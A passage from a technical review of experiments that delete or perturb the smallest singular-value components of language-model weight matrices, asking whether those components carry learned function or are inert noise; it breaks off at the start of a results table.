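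In the up-projection matrix of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 among both the upper and lower outliers and was much lower between the edges. An overlap of 0.5 means a quarter of the direction's squared length lies along a single eigenvector, compared with less than 2 percent by chance.

Block 10 of the other two models followed the same pattern:

- The query, key and value matrices had upper outliers with high overlap.
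- The attention-output matrices had neither strong outliers nor noticeable overlap.
- Lower outliers with raised overlap appeared in Pythia's up- and down-projections and in Llama's key, value and up-projection matrices. They also appeared in Llama's gate matrix, a third feed-forward matrix that controls how much of the up-projection's output passes through.

All the matrices with lower outliers are non-square, as the Marchenko–Pastur law requires.

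Other blocks fit the pattern less well. In Llama's block 5, the smallest components showed overlap in every type of matrix except attention-output. The query matrix in that block is square, so its smallest singular values can't lie below the lower edge. Some of its directions therefore match the data even though their singular values belong to the bulk.

Staats and colleagues also tracked the overlap in Pythia's block 10 during training. There was none at the start. After 1,000 updates, the strongest components of every matrix type had begun to align with the activations. The smallest components of the up- and down-projections aligned only later in training. In the attention-output matrix, the early overlap later faded.

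A high overlap is good evidence that training shaped a direction, but it doesn't measure how much the component contributes, because a direction gets the same score whether it matches the eigenvector with the largest variance or one along which the inputs hardly vary.

A low overlap is weaker evidence. Suppose an input direction is spread evenly over the 60 activation directions with the most variance. Its dot product with each is 1/√60, or about 0.13, so it scores the same as a random direction even though it lies entirely within the part of the space that the inputs use most. If the bulk held structure like this, the overlap measure could easily miss it.

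### Deleting one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues next deleted components from Pythia-410M. They ordered each matrix's components by singular value and divided them into tenths. They then chose one type of matrix, deleted the same tenth from every matrix of that type, and measured how much perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They restored the model before repeating the test with the next tenth.

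Pythia-410M has 24 blocks, and each of these matrices has 1,024 components, so one deletion removes about 102 components from each matrix, or about 2,450 in total. Unlike truncation, this procedure can remove the middle of the spectrum while keeping the bottom.

| Type of matrix | Shape | Effect of deletion on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 1024 × 1024 | Largest for the top tenth, then smaller and smaller down the spectrum |
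| Attention-output | 1024 × 1024 | Large for the top tenth, otherwise slight |
| Up- and down-projection | 1024 × 4096 | Largest for the top tenth, but larger for the bottom tenth than for the middle ones |

In the up- and down-projections, deleting the bottom tenth of the components did more damage than deleting the tenth around the median, and the size of the edit can't explain this. In a noise matrix of this shape, the bottom tenth holds about 3 percent of the energy and the tenth around the median holds about 9 percent, so deleting the bottom tenth is the smaller edit.

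The lower outliers are the most likely reason. The middle tenths consist of bulk components, while the bottom tenth contains the lower outliers and probably some bulk components too, because the tenths don't line up with the edges of the bulk. Deleting only the singular values below the lower edge would show the effect of the lower outliers alone.

In the version they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Staats and colleagues state more directly that deleting the singular values that deviate from random matrix theory raises perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk. They also found that in a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a particular task), the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential tenth. They propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information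 than directions with larger ones.

So the damage from truncation can come from the lower outliers rather than the bulk, but the same experiment doesn't show that the bulk is inert. In the query, key and value matrices, components well below the top of the spectrum also mattered. These matrices are square, so everything below the upper edge is bulk. If more than 102 singular values lie above that edge, the second-highest tenth includes some upper outliers, which could explain why it mattered. That explanation is less plausible for components further down.

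Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time can also miss structure that is spread across many components. If hundreds of weak components carry the same content, the network may still work without any one tenth of them but fail without half. Larger deletions can reveal such structure.

### Deleting about a third of the attention components

Dewage and colleagues deleted much larger parts of the spectrum from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each attention matrix, they calculated an upper edge and counted the components above it, which they called outliers. In some runs, they deleted all the outliers. In others, they deleted the same number of components, or three quarters of that number, chosen at random from below the edge.

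They tested the models, without further training, on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two possible answers per question. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each deletion. Random guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and about 50% on PIQA.

| Model and matrices | Deleted components | Share of the edited matrices' components | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
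|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention matrices | 139,754 below the edge | 27% | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention matrices | 186,273 below the edge | 36% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention-output only | 47,676 below the edge | 36% | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value only | 7,013 below the edge | 21% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |
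| Mistral-7B, all attention matrices | 112,458 outliers | 34% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |

Deleting the outliers from Mistral-7B reduced its scores almost to the level of guessing on all three tests. Deleting even more components from below the spectral edge in LLaMA-2-7B's matrices left most of its ability on HellaSwag and PIQA intact. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers hold a dominant part of what the model has learned, but that the bulk "is not purely noise".

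The LLaMA-2-7B results support the second half of that conclusion well. The larger deletion lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.9 points, which is 62 percent of the model's margin over guessing. The test has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is less than half a point. Lower outliers can't explain the drop either, because the model's attention matrices are square.

The comparison between deleting outliers and deleting the bulk is much less reliable. Dewage and colleagues never made both deletions in the same model, so differences between Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B could contribute to the gap in results.

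The deletions also matched only in the number of components removed, and outliers are by definition the strongest components. Deleting them removed between 44 and 88 percent of the energy of Mistral-7B's attention matrices, depending on the matrix type. According to the reported energy shares, the larger deletion in LLaMA-2-7B removed only about 7 percent from the query and key matrices and 11 percent from the other two types.

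No bulk deletion could have removed as much energy as the Mistral edit, because all the components below the edge in LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices hold only 12 percent of the energy. A fairer comparison would delete just enough outliers to remove the same 7 or 11 percent as the bulk deletions, which might mean only a handful of components per matrix.

### Where the boundary was drawn

The upper edge that Dewage and colleagues calculated is too low for square matrices, because they estimated the noise level with an approximate formula:

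noise variance = median(σ²)/(1 + γ)

where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter one. They say that the exact median "differs slightly" from this formula, but for a square matrix the difference is large.

On this scale, the standard upper edge for σ² is the noise variance times (1 + √γ)². For a square noise matrix scaled to a true noise variance of 1, the edge is 4 for σ² and therefore 2 for σ. The median of σ² is about 0.65, because many singular values are close to zero. Dividing this median by 1 + γ = 2 gives an estimated noise variance of 0.33, a third of the true value. The calculated edge for σ is therefore √(0.33 × 4), or 1.14, and almost a third of the noise singular values lie above it.

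The next table shows what this rule would report for pure noise, next to the averages that Dewage and colleagues found in trained matrices. (Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small model from Alibaba.)

| Matrix | Shape | "Outliers" in pure noise | Reported outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four attention types | 4096 × 4096 | 1,287, with 72% of the energy | 1,392 to 1,519, with 79 to 88% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1024 × 4096 | 138, with 25% | 219, with 43% |
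| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 × 896 | 11, with 15% | 13, with 15.6% |

The noise figures assume the standard edge. The close match for Qwen2.5-0.5B supports this assumption, since its value matrices seem to have few strong components.

LLaMA-2-7B's matrices differ from noise. The components above the calculated edge hold more energy than they would in a noise matrix, especially in the query and key matrices. But we can't get the number of true outliers from the reported counts, even by subtracting 1,287, because the calculated edge falls in the middle of the noise spectrum.

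The rule also creates an apparent difference between types of matrix. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads (separate attention units) share one set of keys and values, so its value matrices are 1024 by 4096 instead of square. Dewage and colleagues report that the value matrices have an average of 219 outliers, compared with 1,535 for the query matrices, and suggest that what the value matrices have learned is spread over many components. But this difference is sevenfold, and noise matrices of the same two shapes would differ ninefold. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query matrices have 350 outliers and the value matrices 13, a ratio of about 27, while noise alone would give about 25.

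The error affects the two kinds of deletion differently. When Dewage and colleagues deleted "outliers" from Mistral-7B, they probably also deleted much of the upper bulk. The model's query matrices have 1,511 components above the calculated edge, where noise alone would produce 1,287. The collapse therefore shows that the model can't work without the strongest third of its attention components, but not how much of the damage came from losing those above the true edge.

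An edge that is too low strengthens the evidence from the bulk deletions, because the rule then treats the stronger bulk components as outliers and keeps them. LLaMA-2-7B lost most of its margin on MMLU even with those components intact.

Each deletion used one random selection, and Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller study would average over several. This is probably a minor problem for LLaMA-2-7B. The larger deletion removed more than half of all eligible components from 128 matrices, so chance differences between selections should largely average out. A single selection is riskier for the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where the deletion removed about 27 percent of the eligible components. If a few crucial components caused the damage, most other selections might have spared any given one of them.

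### The collapse in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices

Deleting 7,013 weak components from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices lowered the model's MMLU score by 40.6 points, while deleting almost seven times as many from its attention-output matrices lowered it by 5.4. This looks like strong evidence that the bulk contains learned content, but there are other explanations.

First, the value matrices can have lower outliers. Staats and colleagues found some in Llama-3.1-8B, and the directions of these outliers overlapped with the activations. Dewage and colleagues drew from all components below the upper edge, so their selection would have included about 27 percent of any lower outliers. Their result therefore doesn't separate the effect of those outliers from that of the bulk.

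The edit was also larger than one would expect from its component count. By the reported shares, it removed about 15 percent of the value matrices' energy, compared with about 8 percent for the attention-output deletion. Four query heads share each value head in this model, so an error in a value head affects more query heads than it would in LLaMA-2-7B.

Dewage and colleagues got a very different result from the same value matrices when they set to zero the 98,866 individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero. MMLU accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. Similar edits to the query and key matrices lowered it by 17.2 and 21.8 points. The smaller loss for the value matrices isn't surprising, because the zeroed weights made up less than a tenth of a percent of their entries and probably held only a percent or two of their energy. These numbers alone therefore don't show that the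 value matrices are the least important of the three.

The way the benchmarks are scored may also matter. After the deletion, the model scored between 24.6 and 26.5 percent in all four MMLU subject groups, which is close to guessing, but it kept about 90 percent of its margin over guessing on PIQA. The evaluation software that Dewage and colleagues used normally scores MMLU by the probabilities of the letters A to D, while for HellaSwag and PIQA it compares the probabilities of whole answers. The model may have kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to connect an answer with its letter.

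Dewage and colleagues instead suggest that tests of knowledge depend on information spread more widely over the spectrum. Scoring MMLU by the text of the answers would help decide between these explanations. It would be just as useful for LLaMA-2-7B, where the MMLU score also fell much further than the scores on the other two tests.

### Adding noise instead of deleting components

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know why language models break down after many small edits to their stored facts. To find out, they studied which parts of LLaMA-3-8B's feed-forward matrices the model's general abilities depend on.

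They first rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest components, keeping just enough to make up 5 percent of the sum of the singular values, which is at most 5 percent of the components. The model recovered about 62.6 percent of its original performance on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that could do little more than answer in the right format might also recover a good part of its score.

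Their second test used a matched control. They divided the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum of the singular values. For each group G, they added a random matrix that responds only to that group's input directions:

Δ = sum of αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all i and over every j in G

where each αᵢⱼ is an independent normal random number. They then scaled Δ so that the edit had the same total energy for every group. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced the GLUE scores, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect. A similar test on output directions gave similar results.

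These results support the view that the strongest components matter most, but they reveal less about the weak ones. The original components stayed in the matrix, so nothing they contributed was missing. What the test measures is how much damage new noise does when it enters through a given set of directions. If G has k components and x_G is the part of the input that lies along their directions, the added noise changes the output by about

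ε‖x_G‖/√k

where ε is the length of the edit (the square root of its energy) and ‖x_G‖ is the length of x_G. The top groups have fewer components, because each one contributes more to the sum. If the top group had 100 components and the bottom group 600, the same length of input would produce about 2.4 times as much disturbance in the top group. The inputs may also be larger along the top directions, which would widen the gap.

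This test could also easily miss lower outliers. Each of LLaMA-3-8B's feed-forward matrices has 4,096 components, and at least 410 of them must be in the bottom group. If 40 of those were lower outliers, they would receive less than a tenth of the added noise. The small effect on the bottom groups therefore doesn't contradict the damage that Staats and colleagues found in Pythia.

Zhang and colleagues then used their finding to protect models during editing. Their method, REVIVE, takes the update that an editing method proposes and removes every part that involves a dominant input or output direction, so the new facts have to go into the weaker directions. They made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B with an existing method called MEMIT, using facts from the question-answering dataset ZsRE. With REVIVE, the edits scored 83.45 percent on efficacy, which measures how reliably the model gives the new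 answers.

The weaker directions can therefore store a lot of usable content without destroying the model's general abilities. This is evidence against the idea that whatever passes through those directions has no effect on the rest of the network. We can't infer from it whether pretraining had already stored content there, and an update confined to weak directions can still create large singular values.

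## Why can a component with a small singular value matter so much?

A component's singular value measures how much the matrix scales inputs along one direction. The component's effect on the network also depends on how large those inputs usually are and how strongly the rest of the network responds to the output. Either can make up for a small singular value. A component that is unnecessary in a pretrained model may also become necessary after fine-tuning.

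### Large inputs along a weakly amplified direction

A component's contribution to the layer's output, σ(v·x)u, has a squared length of σ²(v·x)². The average of this squared length over the inputs that the layer receives in practice is the component's output share:

output share = σ² × mean of (v·x)²

The components' output directions are perpendicular, so the squared lengths of their contributions add up. The output shares of all the components therefore sum to the layer's mean squared output, excluding the fixed offset. For the same reason, deleting a set of components produces a mean squared change in the output equal to the sum of their shares.

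Suppose one component has a singular value of 2 and a mean squared input of 0.01, so its output share is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Another has a singular value of 0.1 and a mean squared input of 25, so its share is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The second component contributes about six times as much to the output, but truncation would delete it first.

Components rank the same by singular value and by output share if the inputs are equally large in all directions, but real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The lower outliers in BERT and Pythia, whose input directions overlap with the activations, might therefore have larger output shares than expected from their singular values.

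Part of a component's share of the output may also be replaceable by a constant. If v·x were always 5, the second component would add 0.5u to every output, so an engineer could delete it and add 0.5u to the layer's offset without changing any output. In general, the mean of (v·x)² is the square of the mean of v·x plus its variance, and changing the offset makes up for everything except the variance.

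### Truncation weighted by activations

Compression methods can take the inputs into account when they choose what to delete. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over a sample of real inputs, and let S be a matrix such that M = SSᵀ. If W′ replaces W, the mean squared error in the output equals the energy of (W − W′)S. The method therefore truncates WS instead of W, and then undoes the multiplication:

W′ = (truncated WS) × S⁻¹

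The squared singular values of WS also sum to the mean squared output, so truncating WS removes as little of that output as possible.

The weighted method can work better than deleting the components of W with the smallest output shares. Suppose two components each have a singular value of 1, and the inputs along v₁ and v₂ are always equal. Deleting either component loses half of their joint output. But a single new component that multiplies the input along v₁ by u₁ + u₂ reproduces the output exactly, and the weighted method finds such combinations.

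SVD-LLM, a compression method by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), uses this kind of weighting. Xu (2026) adapted it in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* and compared it with plain truncation on the unembedding, a language model's last matrix. This matrix turns the final hidden state (the list of numbers that the last layer produces) into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In ten models, Xu removed 20 percent of the unembedding's rank by each method and corrected the offset, without retraining.

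Plain truncation did much more damage than weighted truncation. Xu reports the damage as a change in loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. The reported ranges therefore imply that perplexity after plain truncation was at least 1.3 times as high as after weighted truncation in every model, and could have been almost 5 times as high in the worst case. About half of the directions that weighted truncation removed (47 to 63 percent) were still among the fifth with the smallest singular values. Many directions in that fifth were therefore good candidates for deletion, but plain truncation did its damage by removing all of them.

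In Llama-3.1-8B, large inputs more than made up for the unembedding's small singular values. The final state's deviation from its average had 4.5 times as much energy in the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values as in a random set of the same size. The unembedding amplified this part of the state weakly, but deleting that part still changed the logits 19 percent more, in squared distance, than deleting random directions.

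In the other nine models, deleting the smallest directions changed the logits less than deleting random ones did. But it raised the loss more in all ten models, so the size of the output can't be the whole explanation.

### Small differences that decide the next word

A model converts logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and changes among very unlikely tokens have almost no effect.

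One of Xu's examples is a sentence that begins "She poured the milk into the". Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" about 50 percent each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 73 and 27 percent. The squared distance between the old and new logits is 0.5. If we moved the logits of 50,000 implausible tokens up or down by 0.1 each, the squared distance would be 500, a thousand times larger, but the prediction would hardly change.

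Xu tested whether the smallest singular directions of the unembedding have this kind of disproportionate effect. The test covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Each model read 128 tokens from each of 1,024 web documents and predicted the next token. Xu then replaced the part of the final state in the bottom 5 percent of singular directions with its average over 512 other documents. This removed what was specific to each document in those directions and left the rest of the state unchanged.

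As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random sets of directions and rescaled each change to the same length as the bottom-band change. Measured by squared distance, the bottom-band change moved the logits only 9 to 29 percent as far as the random changes did. Yet in every model it changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much. It changed which token was most probable in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

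### The consequence spectrum

To find out where in the spectrum this happens, Xu divided the directions into twenty bands of equal size, ordered by singular value. For each band, two quantities describe the effect of a change. If dₜ is the change in token t's logit and pₜ is the token's original probability, they are

D = sum of dₜ² over all tokens
F = ½ × sum of pₜ(dₜ − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average of the logit changes weighted by probability, and the logits are shifted so that the dₜ sum to zero. D counts every token equally. F counts tokens by their probability, and for small changes it approximates how far the predicted distribution moves.

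The consequence spectrum is each band's F/D divided by the F/D of random directions. A value of 1 means that the band's changes affect the prediction as much as random changes do for the same amount of logit movement. For a single direction, σ² multiplies both F and D and cancels, so a small singular value doesn't by itself make the value high.

Most of the spectrum behaved like random directions, with values within about a factor of two of 1. The values rose steeply only in the last few bands, and the bottom band had the highest value in every model, about 12 to 38. So the result is no reason to think that weakly amplified directions in general are unusually important for the prediction.

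In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band. The top band matters because it changes the logits by a large amount, and the bottom band because it changes the differences between a few important logits.

### Why likely tokens differ along weak directions

The squared singular value of a direction in the unembedding is the sum of every token's squared coordinate along that direction. This sum weights all tokens equally, including the many in a 50,000-token vocabulary that a model rarely predicts.

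A direction could have coordinates of +1 or −1 for 500 common tokens and 0 for all the others, which gives a squared singular value of 500. Along another direction, all 50,000 tokens could have coordinates of +0.2 or −0.2, which gives a squared singular value of 2,000. The first direction has half the singular value of the second, but it can separate two common tokens by 2 instead of 0.4. Deleting the first direction would therefore greatly affect the choice between common tokens, even though it would change the average token very little.

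Xu measured this for the two most probable tokens in each document. The difference between their rows in the unembedding determines how a change in the state affects the odds between them. A random 5 percent of the directions would hold about 5 percent of this difference's squared length. The bottom band holds less than that for two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, because its singular values are small, but several times as much for the two most probable tokens. In tests at earlier positions in the web documents, it held 18 to 28 percent for the top two.

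Much of this is because the leading candidates are common tokens. Pairs of tokens drawn according to how often the models predict them already had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn uniformly. The share for the actual candidates in a given context was another 29 to 59 percent higher than for these common pairs.

Two other tests support the explanation. When Xu flattened the predicted probabilities, so that many tokens became almost equally likely, the bottom band lost its disproportionate effect and had less effect than the random changes. Xu also replaced the bottom-band part of one document with that of another, whose top token was the first document's second choice. In nine of the ten models, this closed 15 to 54 percent of the gap in the odds between the two tokens, beyond what random replacements closed. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

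The reason training arranges the directions this way is less clear. In simplified models of next-token prediction that Xu cites, the part of the output weights that rules out implausible tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that sets the odds among plausible ones stays finite. That would leave the finer distinctions with smaller singular values. Xu's data fit that prediction, but they don't establish that the top directions rule out implausible tokens.

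### What follows for truncating the unembedding

Plain truncation raised the loss more than deleting directions at random did. When Xu removed 20 percent of the rank, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats (units of natural-logarithm loss), which made perplexity 1.1 to 3.5 times as high as with random deletion. Plain truncation also did worse in every model when Xu removed 5 or 10 percent.

Xu then kept the same singular directions but ranked them by how much removing each one should change the prediction, as measured by F on the calibration documents. At the 20 percent level, truncating by this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation did. This ranking and the ranking by singular value shared at most 27 percent of the directions to remove. Part of the increase in loss from plain truncation is therefore avoidable, and comes from choosing directions by singular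 value alone.

The damage varied widely between documents. In the median document, the bottom-band change raised the loss by about as much as a random change, or slightly less. The 10 percent of documents with the largest excess over the random change accounted for 63 to 115 percent of the total excess. This share can exceed 100 percent because the combined excess of the other documents can be negative. Because the damage is so concentrated, a short evaluation could easily miss most of it.

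The result is also more relevant to lower outliers than to the bulk. Pythia-1B's unembedding is 50,304 by 2,047, and in a noise matrix of that shape no squared singular value would be below about 64 percent of the mean. In the ten trained models, the squared singular values in the bottom band average only 31 to 41 percent of the mean for the whole matrix. If we estimate the noise level from the matrix's overall variance, the bottom band is mostly below the range noise would produce. That estimate may be too high, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

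### Earlier and conflicting results on the unembedding

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already found that removing the bottom band after the final layers raises the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. As Xu points out, that comparison didn't make the two changes equal in length. In eight of Xu's models, the bottom-band change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the energy of an unscaled random one. The larger effect could therefore have come from the larger edit, but Xu's equal-length comparison rules this out.

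Cancedda also found that removing these directions at intermediate layers raises the loss by affecting attention sinks, the positions that attention heads attend to when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The loss rises here because later layers use the directions for something other than scoring tokens.

A component can also affect the prediction through the normalization just before the unembedding, which divides the state by its overall size. Suppose the rest of the state has length 10, and a neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 7.5 that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so it hardly affects any logit directly. The total length rises to 12.5, and normalization shrinks everything else to 80 percent of its former size. The logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes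 neurons that work this way. Xu held the normalization fixed in the main experiment, and so measured the direct effect separately. The disproportionate effect remained when Xu let the normalization change.

Other researchers have found that removing the smallest directions at the final layer barely changes the ranking of the top tokens or accuracy on tasks. Xu tried one of these removals, from a method called HARP, on Llama-3.1-8B, and it changed the top token more often than random removals of equal length did. The original evaluation used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the disagreement.

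The unembedding is also a special case because no later layer can compensate for a change to it. Later layers can dampen or amplify changes to feed-forward and attention matrices, so we can't assume that those changes have the same range of effects.

### Deleting before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues proposed that small components matter mainly when a model is trained further. They tested this with BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In one version, they deleted a tenth of the components from every weight matrix except the embeddings, then fine-tuned the model on BoolQ. In the other, they fine-tuned the model first and then deleted the components.

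Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning had no clear effect on final accuracy, which stayed within the variation between five training runs. Deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The largest tenth mattered in both cases, and deleting it after fine-tuning brought the model close to random guessing.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small components. But the model could recover only when the deletion came before fine-tuning, which could then repair the damage or teach the model to manage without the missing components. The same pattern could therefore appear if fine-tuning had left the small components unchanged and had only adjusted the rest of the model to work with them.

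A more direct experiment would undo the fine-tuning in those directions without deleting them. If P projects an input onto the small components' input directions, the edited matrix would be

W_fine-tuned(I − P) + W_pretrained P

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix responds to the small directions exactly as the pretrained one did, and to all other directions as the fine-tuned one does. If accuracy fell, the model would need something that fine-tuning had changed in its response to those directions. If accuracy stayed the same while deletion still reduced it, the model would need the response it had before fine-tuning.

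*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a personal project, reports the effects of deleting components from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, at different stages of fine-tuning on several language tasks. Small components were essential early in fine-tuning, especially in the first feed-forward layers, but became less important with longer training. This doesn't fit a simple account in which fine-tuning gradually stores its results in the small components. Perhaps a briefly fine-tuned model separates the classes by a narrow margin, so that small disturbances can reverse its answers. The project is only slight evidence, but it suggests that one measurement after fine-tuning may not represent the whole process.

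### Does fine-tuning explain the conflicting results?

Staats and colleagues use their experiment to reconcile two earlier findings. They propose that small components matter after fine-tuning but can be removed safely before it. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, fine-tuned models before compressing them and found that small singular values were important. Sharma and colleagues truncated models without further fine-tuning and saw the gains from LASER.

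Staats and colleagues' own results from Pythia count against the second half of this claim. Pythia had not been fine-tuned, yet the tenth of its feed-forward components with the smallest singular values mattered more than the middle tenths. LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Further training doesn't always make small components indispensable. In Chen and colleagues' math tests, LASER also helped Phi-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both trained to follow instructions, when the prompt had few examples.

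There are simpler reasons for the two sets of results to differ. LASER edits a single matrix to suit one task, whereas a compression method must preserve performance while shrinking much more of the network. Fine-tuning may contribute to the disagreement, but the BoolQ experiment changes only the order of fine-tuning and deletion, so it can't show how much these other differences matter.

Staats and colleagues also suggest that truncating an aligned model (one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour) could erase its alignment. This is possible, but a BERT classifier that answers yes or no can't test it, because it has no such behaviour to lose. Testing it would require truncating an aligned model and comparing its loss of safety behaviour with its loss of general ability, with a matched control for the size of the edit. Staats and colleagues also cite evidence that alignment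 can reduce performance on some tasks, and propose that LASER might improve scores by removing some of alignment's effects. This explanation is doubtful because the original LASER experiments used GPT-J and RoBERTa, which had no alignment training to remove. The abstract of Staats and colleagues' later conference version doesn't mention alignment.

In the unembedding, at least, the effect doesn't require training beyond pretraining. Xu found it in ten base models, and found the same peak at the smallest singular directions in instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

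### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Recent studies of reinforcement learning give more direct evidence about which parts of a weight matrix later training changes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems such as math questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce example answers.

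*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that this kind of reinforcement learning changes the weights mainly outside their principal directions, which are the directions with the largest singular values. The singular values change little, and the principal directions rotate less than they do in supervised fine-tuning, which changes the principal weights and distorts the spectrum. A web summary, also called *the path not taken*, reports that reinforcement learning tends not to change the weights that contribute most to the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning tends to change them.

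The proposed explanation has three parts. First, a limit on how far each update can move the model's predictions keeps the weight changes small. Second, the pretrained weights steer these changes towards directions where the loss has low curvature and the spectrum stays nearly the same. Third, limited numerical precision rounds away many very small updates, so the changes look sparser than they are.

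An update can avoid the principal directions without favouring the smallest components, though. If we call the top tenth of a square matrix's input and output directions principal, a random update would already have 81 percent of its energy outside both groups. The remaining nine tenths include the whole bulk and any lower outliers.

Studies also disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning changes weights differently from reinforcement learning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* finds that both methods leave the singular values almost unchanged, preserve the directions with the largest singular values and progressively change those with smaller ones. But training on commonsense questions consistently enlarged the top singular values of LLaMA3-8B. The amount of fine-tuning, the learning rate and the data could all affect the outcome.

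Rotation is also a poor measure of how much training has added to the bulk, because directions rotate more easily when their singular values are close together. If two neighbouring singular values are 1.000 and 1.001, and training adds a symmetric coupling of 0.001 between them, their directions rotate by about 32 degrees. If the singular values were 10 and 5, the same coupling would rotate them by only about 0.01 degrees. In the 4096 by 4096 noise example with an upper edge of 2.56, the average gap between singular values is about 0.0006, so even tiny updates can thoroughly mix neighbouring directions in the bulk. Upper outliers are much farther apart, so their directions rotate less. We would expect this pattern even from an update with no preference for small components.

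Measuring the update itself, ΔW, avoids this problem. If the columns of V are the original input directions of the smallest tenth of the components, the energy of ΔWV measures how much training changed the matrix's response to those directions. In a square matrix, an update spread evenly across input directions would have about a tenth of its energy there. A larger share would show that training changed the response to these directions disproportionately, but a deletion or replacement experiment would still be needed to test whether the change mattered.

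*ISO* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning leaves each matrix's singular values nearly unchanged. Its training method therefore keeps the original values as its basis and adapts the input and output directions. With this kind of training, a component can acquire a new function without becoming larger, so its singular value doesn't show whether truncation would remove something the model has just learned.

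## How can inert residue be told from spread-out function?

Neither a component's size nor the fit to the noise law shows whether a network needs that component. Deleting each component separately and noting which deletions change nothing can give the wrong answer for every component in a bulk of hundreds or thousands.

### Why one-at-a-time deletion fails

Suppose a bulk has 1,000 components, and deleting any one raises the loss by 0.0002. If the choice of test text causes a measurement error of 0.002, each effect is a tenth of the error, so every component looks inert. But if the effects add up, deleting all 1,000 raises the loss by 0.2 and perplexity by 22 percent, because e^0.2 is about 1.22.

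To make an effect of 0.0002 twice as large as the error, a researcher would have to reduce the error twentyfold, which takes about 400 times as much test text. Deleting 100 components at a time requires far less text, because each group then adds 0.02, ten times the original error.

Deleting one component can also raise the loss by much less than that component's share of the total effect. Suppose all 1,000 components contribute equally to one signal, and the loss rises with the square of the amount of signal removed. This is typical near the end of training, when small changes in either direction make the loss slightly worse. If removing the whole signal raises the loss by 0.2, removing one component raises it by a millionth of that, or 0.0000002. Removing a tenth of the components raises it by 0.002, which is no more than the measurement error.

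In the redundant case, deleting any single component has no effect. Suppose each of the 1,000 components adds 0.01 to a signal, for a total of 10, and a later layer works normally as long as the signal is at least 3. Deleting any 700 components then has no effect, but deleting 800 makes the layer fail. Components of one matrix can be redundant even though their directions are perpendicular, because different parts of the input can carry the same information and a later layer can read several outputs together.

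A researcher therefore has to delete the whole bulk. Almost any edit that large damages a network, so the researcher also has to compare the result with those of other edits of the same size.

### A controlled design from the top of the spectrum

Shihab and colleagues made such comparisons for the strongest components. They edited four models with up to 14 billion parameters and tested each on five reasoning benchmarks. Their main edit deleted the top 1 percent of components (two out of 128) from the query and key weights of each attention head. In the layers they chose in Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1 percent held 37.6 percent of the energy.

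Shihab and colleagues tested whether any edit of this size would do the same damage by comparing the deletion with a random edit. If the deleted part is UΣVᵀ, deleting it means adding −UΣVᵀ to the weights. The control instead adds −PΣQᵀ, where P and Q contain random perpendicular directions. The two changes have the same singular values, and therefore the same energy, but the control leaves the learned components in place. They averaged the control results over five fixed random draws.

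Other controls changed one property at a time. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the five benchmarks.

| Edit | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | – |
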